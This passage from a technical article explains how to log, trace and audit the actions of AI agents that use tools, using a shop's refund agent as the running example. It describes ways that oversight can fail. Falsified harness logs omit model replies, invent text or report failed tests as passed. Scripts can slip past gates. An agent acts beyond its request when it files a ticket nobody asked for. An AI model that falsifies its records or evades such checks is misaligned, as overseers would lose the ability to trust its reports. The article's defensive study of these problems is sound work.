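| Steiner and colleagues, cart and checkout tasks | F1 score 0.77 | MCP tools: F1 score 0.92 |
| Lou and colleagues, WebArena with GPT-5 | 36.5% success | Browser plus APIs written by people: 49.9% success |
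| Bechard and colleagues, 729 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% success, $3.97 per task | MCP tools: 39.2%, $0.58; command line: 78.7%, $1.22 |

The F1 score combines the share of the right items that an agent found with the share of its answers that were right. The MCP agents in Steiner and colleagues' shops used a different search engine from the one on the web pages, so their lead in finding products may partly reflect better search. The cart and checkout result is closer to the refund agent's work because it depends more on carrying out steps correctly.

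MCP tools did well in the first study and badly in the last mainly because of what the tools could do. Steiner and colleagues wrote their tools for the shops in the test. Bechard and colleagues, most of whom work only for ServiceNow, used existing open-source MCP servers without extending them. In one run, an agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket instead. Restricting an agent's tools limits the damage it can cause, but can also lead it to do something nobody asked for.

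Lou and colleagues also tested tools that a language model had written by recording sequences of clicks. These mostly helped agents whose models were weaker than the model that wrote the tools. GPT-5's WebArena score fell from 52.9% to 50.9% with one set of these tools and from 39.2% to 37.4% with another. These tools appear in a log like any other typed call, but they still click through a page that may have changed, so a call may not do what its name and arguments indicate.

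An agent can also have access to both tool calls and web pages. Bechard and colleagues gave one agent a browser and a command line and told it to prefer the command line for data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, it still used the browser for 82% of its calls. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tests the ability to choose between a graphical interface and tools, among other skills. If the refund agent could reach both the staff page and `issue_refund`, the shop would have to enforce its limits on both.

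These scores give little information about unwanted side effects, because Bechard and colleagues' automatic checks confirm that the requested change exists but not that everything else stayed the same. The researchers also audited the requests that altered data and found that unintended changes were rare for both browser and command-line agents, but most of the tasks were simple and took only a few requests on a single system.

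### WebMCP: tools offered by a page

WebMCP combines tool calls with web pages by letting a page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes it as a proposed web standard. A developer either registers a JavaScript function as a tool or adds annotations to an existing HTML form. The shop's staff page could offer `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount, and the function could run the same code as the "Refund" button. The agent doesn't have to find the button, the employee can still watch the page, and the page's login still applies.

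The log then shows one named call instead of five browser actions. Chrome's debugging interface can record every WebMCP call an agent makes, according to the Chromestatus notice for the trial. A gate in the browser can compare the refund amount with the limit before the page's function runs. The page's developer still decides when the call counts as finished, because in the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* draft the agent gets its result when the function reports completion. If the function does this as soon as it submits the form, the agent may read "done" before the payment provider has accepted the refund.

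The developer can also attach hints to a tool. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends `consequentialHint` for tools that transfer money or do something irreversible, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. Another hint marks tools that only read data, and a third marks results that may contain text from untrusted people. A dishonest site could label a payment tool as read-only, though. The documentation for agent-browser, a browser automation tool, warns that restricting an agent to certain domains doesn't prevent a page from misdescribing its tools. In separate guidance, Chrome for Developers (2026) advises agent builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hint clearly says otherwise, and to check the tool's name and arguments against the user's request. These checks matter because the agent may have all the logged-in user's permissions.

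WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome's public trial began with version 149, and the Chromestatus notice gives version 157 as the estimated full release. The notice lists no position from the makers of the Firefox and Safari engines. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists a trial that expires on 17 November 2026. In an April 2026 copy of the draft specification, the security section and the steps for asking the user a question while a tool runs were both empty. Chrome's developers designed WebMCP mainly for a browser with a person present, so an agent running overnight on a server would benefit much less from it.

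### MCP Apps: screens supplied by a tool

MCP Apps works in the opposite direction, letting a tool server supply a small web page that appears inside the conversation. Model Context Protocol (2025) proposed the design in November 2025, building on OpenAI's Apps SDK and the open-source project MCP-UI. It became an official extension in January 2026, with support in Claude, ChatGPT, Goose and a preview version of Visual Studio Code (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

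For the shop, the refund server could supply a panel showing the order, a photograph of the broken lamp, an amount field and a "Refund" button. The harness displays the panel in a sandboxed frame, which limits what the panel's code can access. When an employee clicks the button, the panel sends the harness a structured message, and the harness forwards an `issue_refund` call to the server. The employee can therefore use a screen designed for people, and the log still records the order number and the amount. Because the server declares its panels in advance, the harness can also inspect their code before displaying them.

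How much control this provides depends on the harness. Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate for its July 2026 revision says that every action from such a panel takes the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call. The January announcement says only that harnesses can require approval for these actions. The protocol's documentation for Ruby developers makes the harness responsible for consent and notes that the server receives only ordinary requests. The refund server therefore can't determine from the call alone whether an employee clicked the button or the model called the tool. Developers can mark a tool as visible only to the panel, which should keep the model from calling it, but the server still depends on the harness to enforce that restriction.

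A confirmation that exists only in the panel can also fail to appear. If a harness doesn't support MCP Apps, the tool still works and returns text, according to Model Context Protocol documentation. A shop that relies on the panel to show employees the amount before they approve a refund should have its server check whether the harness supports panels, and refuse the refund if the harness doesn't.

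### Shell commands and code

Coding agents usually have a tool that runs any command the model writes, often named something like `run_command`. It has a name and an argument like any other tool, but the argument is a program. If the refund agent writes a script and calls `run_command` with `python refunds.py`, the harness records one call, but the script might issue nine refunds of 60 euros, one more than the daily cap allows. A gate that checks only the command can't detect the number of refunds or their amounts.

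Searching the command for suspicious text doesn't help much. Bechard and colleagues' command-line agents often had trouble with quotation marks when they put data directly into a command. They learned to write the data to a temporary file and refer to that file in the command, and some saved notes to do the same in later tasks. They weren't trying to hide anything, but the same habit in the refund agent would keep the amount out of the recorded command. To reconstruct the refund, the shop would need the file as it was when the command ran.

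In practice, many commands are simpler than this. In Bechard and colleagues' ServiceNow runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97.3% of the agent's calls used `curl`, a program that sends web requests. The researchers also tried replacing the command line with a single general tool, `api_call`, and found that it closed nearly all of the gap between the ready-made MCP tools and the command line. This is useful for oversight because when a tool sends one request at a time, each request is recorded separately and a gate can check it. An agent may therefore keep most of the command line's flexibility without being able to run arbitrary programs. It could not process data in scripts, however, which is useful when a task involves hundreds of records.

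If the agent does need to run code, the shop can recover the individual actions by sending each one through a proxy, a program that receives the code's requests and forwards them:

1. The harness runs the code in a sandbox that can reach only the proxy and contains no payment password.
2. When the code tries to issue a refund, the request goes to the proxy, which reads the order number and the amount.
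3. The proxy records the request and checks it against the shop's rules.
4. If the rules allow it, the proxy adds the payment credentials and forwards the request.
5. The proxy returns the result to the code, which continues with the next refund.

The model has still made only one call, but the shop now records each of the nine refund requests and can refuse any of them. A proxy that also tracks the day's total can allow the first eight refunds and block the ninth. Alternatively, the harness can give the code a function for each MCP tool, so that calling `issue_refund` inside the script sends an ordinary tool call through the usual checks. Like any gate, either approach fails if the code can bypass it.

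The proxy can check only traffic that it can decrypt and interpret, and it doesn't detect what the code does inside the sandbox, such as deleting a file. Rules are also harder to write for general-purpose interfaces. ERPNext, one of the business systems in Bechard and colleagues' study, has an MCP server with seven general tools that can create or change many kinds of record, so a rule about refunds has to identify which records and fields involve money. The agents also found that setting ERPNext's `so_required` field to 1 allowed invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the name suggests, so a rule based on field names alone would have been backwards.

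## Recording actions and joining the records into one trace

A typed tool call is easy to record, but it contains too little to answer most later questions. Suppose an accountant finds a 60-euro refund on order 4417 three months later and asks why the shop paid it. The call contains the order number and the amount, but not the customer's complaint, the limit in force that day or the payment provider's reply, each of which may be stored in a different program.

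### What the record of one action has to contain

To reconstruct the refund, the accountant needs roughly these fields:

| Field | Value for this refund | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | started 14:03:07.4, ended 14:03:08.9 | clock of the program writing the record |
| Order | event 31 of this run | harness |
| Agent | refund agent, version 1.4, and the model's name | harness |
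| User | customer 2209, no employee involved | login |
| Tool | `issue_refund` | model's reply |
| Arguments | order 4417, 60 euros | model's reply |
| Decision | allowed: below 100 euros, 180 of 500 already paid that day | gate |
| Result | refunded, reference 8812 | tool server |
| Cause | event 30, the model reply that contained the call | harness |

Each record needs a separate field for its order because timestamps can be identical or inaccurate. In the sample output of *List Events*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents, a customer's question and the agent's answer have the same timestamp. Clocks on different machines also drift apart, so a lookup made before a refund can appear to have come after it.

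The decision field should include the figures the gate used. If the record contains only "allowed", the accountant can't check the decision, because the day's total has since changed and the shop may have changed the limit.

To explain why the model issued the refund, the shop also has to keep the messages the model had received when it wrote event 30. If the shop asked the model for the reason afterward, the answer would be newly generated text and might not match what led to the call.

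### What the harness, the gateway and the tool server each miss

The harness has the most context because it holds the conversation, the model's replies, the calls it blocked and the results that came back. But its record of a result is only a copy of what the server reported. If the refund server contacted the payment provider twice because the first attempt timed out, the harness still records one call and one result. It also can't record what a script does after it starts, unless the script's requests pass back through the harness.

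A gateway can record calls from many harnesses in one format, along with its own decisions to allow or refuse them. It usually has no record of text sent to the model over another link, such as a complaint, or of calls the harness stopped before sending. It also misses calls that bypass it, including those to a local tool server over stdio.

The tool server can record its own work in detail, including both attempts to reach the payment provider. It also receives every call to its tools, whether or not the call came through the gateway. But it doesn't receive the conversation, and if all the shop's agents log in with one shared account, it can't reliably identify which agent made a call.

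The shop learns more by comparing these logs than by relying on the best one. If a refund appears in the harness's log but not in the server's, either the gateway refused it or the call got lost. If it appears only in the server's log, someone other than the agent may have the credentials. To compare the logs, the shop has to match each record in one with the record of the same action in the others.

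### Session identifiers as a way to group calls

The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Hugging Face first ran its MCP server without sessions. This worked well, but the team could no longer track which of the server's many clients made which calls, so it began using session identifiers for analytics.

Most of the traffic contained no actions to record. According to the foundation, a single tool call could generate over 100 protocol messages, which fits the finding that only about 1% of Hugging Face's MCP traffic was tool calls. Smith also reports that 1.77% of `initialize` messages led to at least one tool call. The 2% elsewhere in his slides, labelled as sessions with more than one call, may be the same measurement, rounded. He warns against treating many tool calls as a sign of success, since a high rate may mean that calls are failing. Logging every protocol message therefore takes a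 lot of space and adds little, and counting calls without their results can mislead.

Session identifiers were never a dependable way to group an agent's work because clients differed so much in how often they opened a session. Grouping by session could split one complaint into several groups or merge a whole day's complaints into one. The July 2026 revision removed the identifier, so operators who want to group calls need a value that the client sends with every request.

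### Trace context in MCP requests

That identifier can come from distributed tracing, which operators of web services already use to follow one piece of work through many programs. A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, with a start, an end, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it.

MCP clients can put this information in a request's `_meta` field under the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, which come from web standards. Model Context Protocol gives this example of a `traceparent`:

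`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The hyphens separate four parts:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole piece of work.
- The next 16 characters identify the caller's span, which becomes the parent of whatever the server does.
- `01` is a flag telling the server that the caller is recording this trace.

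When the harness starts work on a complaint, it picks a random trace identifier. For each tool call, it creates a span and writes that span's identifier into `traceparent`. The server reads the value, creates its own span with the harness's span as the parent, and then does the work. If the server contacts the payment provider, it sends the same trace identifier with its own span as the parent. A program that later collects all the spans can rebuild the tree from the parent identifiers.

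The other two fields are optional. `tracestate` holds data for particular tracing products, such as the priority one of them has given the trace. `baggage` holds names and values that the application chooses, such as `complaint=5521`, so that every program along the route can add them to its records. Since other companies' servers may be on that route, the shop shouldn't put a customer's email address in `baggage`. Model Context Protocol also notes that trace context may include correlation identifiers and tells developers to follow their existing rules for handling such data.

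The names have no prefix, although keys in `_meta` conventionally have a domain-style prefix in MCP. The maintainers made an exception because existing software, including the C# library, already used the plain names. If one library wrote `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and another looked for `traceparent`, the trace would break between them.

OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, points out that the method works the same way over stdio and HTTP because the values travel in `_meta`, not in HTTP headers. The drawback is that a gateway has to read the trace identifier from the body, though it can read the tool's name from a header. A related MCP proposal covers forwarding values from `_meta` to headers.

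### One refund handled by three server instances

Suppose the refund agent makes three calls for the broken lamp, and the load balancer sends each one to a different instance of the refund server. All of the following spans carry the same trace identifier, and short labels stand in for the real span identifiers:

| Span | Parent | Written by | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `h1` | none | harness | agent run for the complaint about the lamp |
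| `h2` | `h1` | harness | call to `check_order`, order 4417 |
| `a1` | `h2` | instance A | finds the order, with no earlier refund |
| `h3` | `h1` | harness | call to `preview_refund`, 60 euros |
| `b1` | `h3` | instance B | returns the preview |
| `h4` | `h1` | harness | call to `issue_refund`, 60 euros |
| `c1` | `h4` | instance C | pays 60 euros, reference 8812 |

The instances never communicate with each other, and C has no information about A's lookup, but the collected spans still show that `a1` and `c1` belong to the same complaint. They also show the order of the calls, even if A's clock is three seconds fast, because the harness timed `h2`, `h3` and `h4` with one clock.

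If the harness sends no `traceparent`, each instance still records the time, the tool, the arguments and perhaps the client's name. The shop can add up its refunds, and anyone can see that C paid 60 euros on order 4417. On a quiet day, an employee could probably match the three records by order number.

Matching by order number stops working if the customer complains by both chat and email and two runs of the agent handle order 4417 in the same minute. The logs then contain two lookups and two previews, and nothing links either lookup to the payment. The shop can't tell whether the run that made the payment had checked for an earlier refund, or whether it acted on the chat or the email. Matching by order number also fails for tools that don't take one, such as a tool that fetches the refund policy.

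Resent calls can also make the server's log ambiguous. After a lost response, the log may show two requests to refund 60 euros on order 4417, each with its own request identifier. The harness may have repeated one call, the model may have asked for the refund twice, or a second run may have asked for it. With trace context, the shop can follow both requests back to the harness and see how many tool calls the model made. Request identifiers aren't enough for this, because each client numbers its own requests and two clients can both send a request number 2.

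A trace can also have gaps, because MCP defines the field names but doesn't require clients to send them. A program that drops `_meta` splits the trace in two. The identifiers are also unverified, since any client can copy or invent a `traceparent`. The server should therefore rely on the login for the user and agent fields. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a proxy for MCP calls that receives a token tied to the agent's session and uses it to fetch the credentials. Such a proxy can use the same token to identify the session in its records.

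Tracing systems also often discard data on purpose, keeping only a sample of traces to save storage. A sample is enough to find out why a service is slow. But if the shop keeps 10% of traces and each refund has its own, it will keep on average fewer than one trace from a day's eight refunds. The shop should exempt tool calls with side effects from sampling or record them separately.

### OpenTelemetry's names for agents and tools

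Trace context connects spans but doesn't specify what they contain. If the harness writes `tool` and the server writes `function_name`, a search for one name misses records that use the other. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies libraries and formats for traces, metrics and logs, defines common names to prevent this. A 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has an `invoke_agent` operation for running an agent and an `execute_tool` operation for calling a tool. An agent's span can contain the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation's identifier and the model.

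Records with the same conversation identifier can have different trace identifiers. A customer who writes again the next day may continue the same conversation, but the harness will probably start a new trace for the new message.

By default, these spans leave out much of what the accountant needs. The model's instructions and the chat history are opt-in fields, partly because they can be long and contain personal data. There is also no predefined operation for a gate's decision or a person's approval. The shop can add its own names for these, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

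All these names may still change. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI and MCP to a separate repository in June 2026. They were still marked as "Development", and the repository had no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry has told the makers of existing libraries not to switch to newer conventions by default, so that current users' searches keep working. As a result, two up-to-date libraries may use different names in the same trace. OpenObserve, for example, warns against `mcp.tool.name`, a plausible name that the conventions don't define, since they use `gen_ai.tool.name` instead.

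### MCP's own Logging feature

MCP also used to have a Logging feature that let a tool server send log messages to the client over the same connection as the results. The refund server could report "payment provider slow, retrying", and the harness could store that message next to the call.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol deprecated its Logging feature in the July 2026 revision. They argue that it duplicated mature logging systems and that its message types and severity levels made every client and server more complex for little benefit. Local servers should write to `stderr` instead, and servers that need structured records should use OpenTelemetry. Nothing within the protocol replaces Logging, according to its *Deprecated features* page for Python developers. The protocol's registry lists the first version released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that can remove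 the feature.

In the Model Context Protocol, a client used to set the level of detail for log messages once, with a separate message. It now has to opt in to log messages in the `_meta` field of each request, and the protocol forbids servers from sending any for a request without that opt-in.

The deprecation causes little trouble for a shop that runs its own refund server. The harness can capture `stderr` from a local server it started, and a remote server can send its spans to the shop's collection system. But the developer has to print the trace identifier on each `stderr` line, because plain text has no field for it.

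A shop that uses another company's server loses more. The old messages reached the client automatically if the server sent them, but OpenTelemetry data goes wherever the server's operator directs it. If the payment company doesn't share its spans, the shop's trace ends at the outgoing call. The shop would have to arrange access by contract, or ask the company to include details in the tool's result, such as the number of payment attempts.

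### Recording messages on a channel that stays open

An ordinary web server already writes one line in its access log for each self-contained request, but it may write only one line for a whole day of messages on a WebSocket. Dounin (2016), in *logging*, a reply on the nginx mailing list, explained that the nginx web server doesn't try to parse or log anything inside a WebSocket connection. A reply to tammini (2016), *Is it possible to log websocket requests in nginx access log*, explained that nginx writes its line once the connection has closed, so if an agent connects at nine and disconnects at five, the line appears at five.

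Those answers are ten years old, but Cloudflare's *WebSocket traffic* describes a similar limit in its Gateway product, which logs the opening HTTP exchange and some network information but none of the messages. Gateway's developers chose this limit. The sample log in WSO2's *Monitoring WebSocket Logs* has separate lines for the opening request, the reply and the individual frames, each with a connection identifier. The shop should check what its own proxy records before relying on its logs, and in most cases the programs at the two ends should record the messages themselves.

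Senders should also number their messages. If a log contains messages 41, 42 and 44 from the harness, the reader knows that the record of message 43 is missing. A WebSocket delivers messages in order while the connection lasts, but a program can still fail to record one, and messages can get lost when the connection drops. The numbering should therefore continue on the next connection.

Numbering each side's messages separately doesn't establish the order of messages between the two sides. Suppose an employee's program sends "stop" as its message 31, and the harness sends message 58 to announce that it is about to issue a refund. Both may have the same timestamp. The ambiguity disappears if every message also carries the number of the last message its sender had received. If message 58 carries 30, the harness hadn't yet received the stop. If it carries 31, the harness had received the stop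 and announced the refund anyway, which is a fault worth investigating.

Providers may not save everything they stream. In its documentation for hosted agents, OpenAI distinguishes events, which report work as it happens, from items, which are the saved messages and tool calls. After a lost connection, a program opens a new stream, holds back the incoming events, fetches the saved items and then applies the events newer than those items. This recovers completed work but not every intermediate event, so a shop that needs those has to save them as they arrive. OpenAI also cautions that a completed turn doesn't guarantee that every tool succeeded, so the result field in the refund's record should come from the tool's own reply.

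### Event logs of agent sessions

A more reliable design makes the log the main record and uses the connection only to deliver copies of it. Anthropic adopted this design for Managed Agents, its service for hosting agents, after problems with an earlier version that kept the harness, the agent's files and the session's history in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the history was lost. Engineers could observe the container only through a WebSocket event stream, where a harness bug, a lost network packet and a crashed container all looked the same. To find the cause, they had to open a command line inside the container, which often held customers' data.

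In the new design, the history is an append-only log, meaning that programs add events to it but don't change earlier ones. It sits outside the harness. Anthropic calls this log the session, which has nothing to do with the sessions that MCP removed. It works as follows:

1. The harness writes an event to the log with `emitEvent` as the agent works.
2. If the harness crashes, a new one starts with `wake` and the session's identifier.
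3. The new harness fetches the earlier events with `getSession` and continues after the last one.

According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the log records every model call, tool call and result, so a customer can reconstruct a whole run. Because the harness depends on the log to recover, Anthropic has a stronger reason to keep it complete than if people only read it after a failure.

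The log also keeps the original events when the harness replaces part of a long conversation with a summary, and `getEvents` can return those that came just before a particular action. For the refund on order 4417, an employee could read the original complaint even if the model was working from a summary by then.

Recovering a run takes less information than explaining every step in it, and the log lacks some of the information needed to explain the steps. The event for the model's thinking shows that the model was making progress but doesn't contain its reasoning. The event for a summary contains a time but no text. According to Anthropic's *Stream Events*, a model request that ends early because of an error or interrupt produces no final event. If an employee stops the agent mid-sentence, the program watching the stream may therefore have the only copy of the unfinished text.

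An update event lists only the configuration fields that changed, so to find the settings in force at the fifth refund, a reader has to start from the original configuration and apply every update up to that point.

Approvals appear as separate events. Anthropic links each one to its tool call through `tool_use_id` and gives the result as "allow" or "deny", with an optional message for a denial. The event has no field for the person who decided, so for a refund of 150 euros, the shop itself has to record which employee clicked "allow" and store that under the event's identifier.

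Customers can also delete a session, including its history. "Append-only" therefore describes only how programs write to the log and doesn't mean that the log will last. Protecting the log from whoever keeps it requires further measures.

### Sub-agents and calls between agents

The refund agent might hand parts of its work to other agents. One examines the photograph of the lamp, and another issues the refund. The tool server's log then shows the second agent's action, but the reason for the payment is in the first agent's findings and the refund agent's instructions.

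A trace can cover work delegated to sub-agents if the coordinator passes its trace context along with the task. Each sub-agent gets its own `invoke_agent` span under the coordinator's span, and its tool calls sit under that. OpenTelemetry recommends marking the `invoke_agent` span `CLIENT` if the sub-agent normally runs in another process and `INTERNAL` if it runs in the same process, so a reader knows whether to expect a second set of records from another program.

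But a span has only one parent, and the refund depended on both the coordinator's instruction and the examination of the photograph. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to other spans for such cases. The harness has to add a link from the refund agent's span to the photograph agent's span, because the tree shows only which agent started the refund agent's work.

Anthropic's logs divide each session into one primary thread and a child thread for each sub-agent the coordinator starts. When one agent messages another, the log records one event for the sender and one for the receiver, so a message that was sent but never arrived leaves only the sender's event. Each child thread's record includes a copy of the agent's definition from when the thread began, so that definition is still available if someone edits the agent later.

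When a sub-agent calls a tool that the customer's own program runs, the service also copies the event to the primary thread, with a field that marks it as a copy. An employee who adds up refunds across all threads without checking that field will count a 60-euro refund as 120 euros.

Tracing gets harder when the other agent belongs to another company. If the shop's agent asks a courier's agent whether the courier damaged the lamp, the shop can send its trace identifier, and the courier can store it with its own records. Each company still holds only its own spans. If they later disagree about what the courier's agent answered, they can use the shared identifier to find the matching records, provided both kept them.

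## Audit trails that an outsider can trust

When two companies disagree about a refund, each can look up the matching records in the other's log but still has to decide whether to believe them. An accountant or regulator reading the shop's log has the same problem. They want to know whether the log contains every refund, whether anyone has changed it, which agent and person were responsible for each refund, and whether the shop has kept the records long enough.

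An auditor also needs a precise claim to test. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. "A person approves all large refunds" is too vague. The shop could instead claim that, under version 3 of its policy, a staff member approved every refund above 100 euros in March before it was issued, and name the payment provider's books and the approval log as the evidence.

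One unapproved refund of 150 euros contradicts this claim, provided the approval log is complete for the period. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that no refund is missing. If a storage failure destroyed an hour of the approval log, the auditor can't tell whether a large refund from that hour was approved. Zhao would report that refund as undecidable and the lost log as a separate fault.

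### Which agent and which person acted

Any client name in MCP metadata comes from the client itself, so it doesn't establish identity, though it is useful for finding bugs. An employee's script could put `refund-agent` in the field, and the refund server would record the same name it records for the real agent.

In OAuth, a common standard for giving programs access to other systems, an authorization server can issue the agent a signed token. The refund server verifies the signature and records which client and user the token belongs to. A script without a valid token can't pass as the agent. But someone who steals a token can use it until it expires, unless the server also requires a secret key that only the agent holds. Tokens also don't show which agent acted if all the shop's agents still share one account.

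The IETF, which develops internet standards, has a working draft called AIMS that applies OAuth to agents. It distinguishes access that a signed-in person approved from access that an agent obtained on its own behalf. According to Zhao, the draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log with only those fields would record that the agent requested a refund, but not that the refund was for 60 euros on order 4417.

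When one agent gives work to another, the log also needs to record the delegation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records the requesting agent's identity, a hash of the event in that agent's log that led to the request, and the limits of the authority the agent passed on. If a coordinator tells a sub-agent to refund up to 60 euros, an auditor can then check both the instruction and the limit. For delegation between companies, the paper recommends a signed token that states the limit. The receiving company can later use the token to prove what it had permission to do, which it couldn't prove with a trace identifier.

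Websites often have little information for identifying agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Only seven published stable identifying text and network addresses that a website could check, and six identified their requests as ordinary Chrome traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically.

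Even a signed token identifies only an account, which someone other than its owner may be using. It also can't show what the owner understood when approving an action.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The shop can start by having the gateway or refund server write the log and giving the agent no credentials to edit it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) enforced this separation in an experiment. A separate process recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, and the harness could reach the network only through that process. None of the harness's 84 runs made an outside connection by another route.

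This protects the log from the agent but not from the shop, which still controls the machine. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that if the operator runs an append-only log, the auditor still has to trust the operator.

### A hash chain of four refunds

In a hash chain, like the one in Kodathala's gateway, each record's hash depends on the record's contents and the previous record's hash. The technique is older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

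Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash. A much weaker rule is enough to show how the chain works. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the order number and the amount, and keep the last three digits:

*h_i* = (7 × *h_(i−1)* + order + amount) mod 1000, with *h_0* = 0

The first refund gives 0 + 4417 + 60 = 4477, so its hash is 477. The second refund was for 90 euros, but someone later changes its amount in the log to 60 to hide the difference.

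| Record | Order | Amount in euros | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4417 | 60 | 477 | 477 |
| 2 | 4421 | 90, changed to 60 | 850 | 820 |
| 3 | 4430 | 60 | 440 | 230 |
| 4 | 4438 | 60 | 578 | 108 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 820 for the second record, where the log has 850. If the forger replaces 850 with 820, the third record no longer matches. But a forger who can edit the whole log can replace all three later hashes. The log then ends in 108 and passes every check. The auditor can detect the change only if someone else has kept the original 578.

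Deleting the fourth record is even easier, because the remaining three still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, therefore lets the verifier supply the latest hash and the number of records from an independent source. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed both changes to the final record because no later record contained its hash.

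### Checkpoints held by someone else

A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash, usually with the number of records, kept by someone outside the shop. Every hour, the shop could send its accountant a message such as "4 records, 578". If the shop signs the message, it can't easily deny having sent it. The accountant learns nothing about the customers but can later detect any change to those four records. The shop could still rewrite records added since the last checkpoint, so more frequent checkpoints leave less of the log exposed. A checkpoint also can't show that a record was true when the program wrote it.

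Checking individual records in a large log requires a more compact method. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches of 100 and build a Merkle tree for each batch, combining the events' hashes in pairs until one hash remains. An auditor can then check a single event, such as a refund, against that final hash using seven intermediate hashes, without seeing the other 99 events.

The researchers publish the final hashes on a blockchain, but they acknowledge that a timestamping service or a public append-only log may be cheaper and simpler when both parties already trust it. They estimate, from test network measurements and assumed prices, that checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a secondary Ethereum network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They didn't test their system against a timestamping service, so their results don't show that a blockchain works better.

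Published checkpoints also help if the shop gives two auditors different versions of its log. Each version can have a valid chain, but only one will match the published hashes.

### Events that were never recorded

A hash chain can detect changes to recorded events, but it can't show that an event was never recorded. Zhao proves this by comparing two histories that leave identical logs. In one, the agent issues eight refunds and logs them all. In the other, it issues nine but omits the last from its log. The eight records can still form an intact chain with valid signatures and checkpoints. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can't certify that either log is complete.

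Dai and colleagues studied the problem using a coding harness that kept its own hash chain. They made the harness omit a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's check, but the researchers found every falsehood by comparing the records with a separate log of traffic between the harness and the model.

A stricter test used comparison rules that were fixed before its 84 new runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented or changed text produced no false alarms on the 84 original records. Reading the records carefully was much less effective. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of 115 altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

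Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects replies that contain several tool calls at once, and it did not save those replies or the rejections. Its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. The researchers also used language models to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. All the experiments used coding tasks of seven minutes or less, so they give only indirect evidence about an agent that issues refunds all day.

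In the shop's case, an auditor can find missing events by comparing the gateway's log with the refund server's. If the gateway recorded eight calls and the server recorded nine payments, the gateway's log is missing one. The auditor should also look for calls that appear only in the gateway's log, because a harness or gateway could record a refund that the server never made.

Where an independent program keeps its record also matters. Dai and colleagues made a harness report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its own log, so the false results also entered the record of model traffic. A separate record of the test programs' exit codes exposed all 11 false results. For the refund agent, the payment provider's books would serve the same purpose.

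Numbered messages also help, but *HANSARD* (2026) points out that they reveal gaps only on monitored channels. If a refund leaves no trace in any available record, comparing the records won't reveal it.

### Receipts from the tool server

A tool server can give the shop independent evidence by signing a receipt for each action. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello that would handle a refund as follows:

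1. The agent sends the refund request with a signed token that contains the shop's public encryption key.
2. The server checks the token and either issues or refuses the refund.
3. The server writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt for the shop, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public append-only log.
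5. The shop later finds the receipt through a hash of the token, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents.

The agent and its harness can't forge a receipt because they don't have the server's signing key. The shop still needs its own copy of the arguments, since the receipt contains only their hash. If the shop runs the refund server itself, an outside auditor will also want a receipt from the payment provider, because otherwise the shop is vouching for its own actions.

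A payment leaves no receipt if the service doesn't issue them, and a dishonest server can sign a false one. The public log might also return only ten of twenty matching receipts. All ten would pass verification, and the shop wouldn't know that the rest were missing. Figuera suggests submitting receipts to several logs or downloading a whole log and searching it locally. In his draft of May 2026, he said adoption was zero and acknowledged that services have little reason to issue receipts.

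Processing time is a smaller obstacle. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) and *AuditWeave* (2026) also measured the cost of protected records:

| System | Processing time | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, chain and checkpoints | 0.048 ms per event, compared with 0.020 ms for plain logging | 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 |
| Figuera, server receipts | 0.45 ms to create, 0.28 ms to verify | 467 bytes per receipt |
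| *Actions with Receipts* | 0.19 ms to write, 0.47 ms to verify | 1,876 bytes per receipt, 16.9% more storage |
| *AuditWeave*, hash chain | about 0.022 ms per event | not given |

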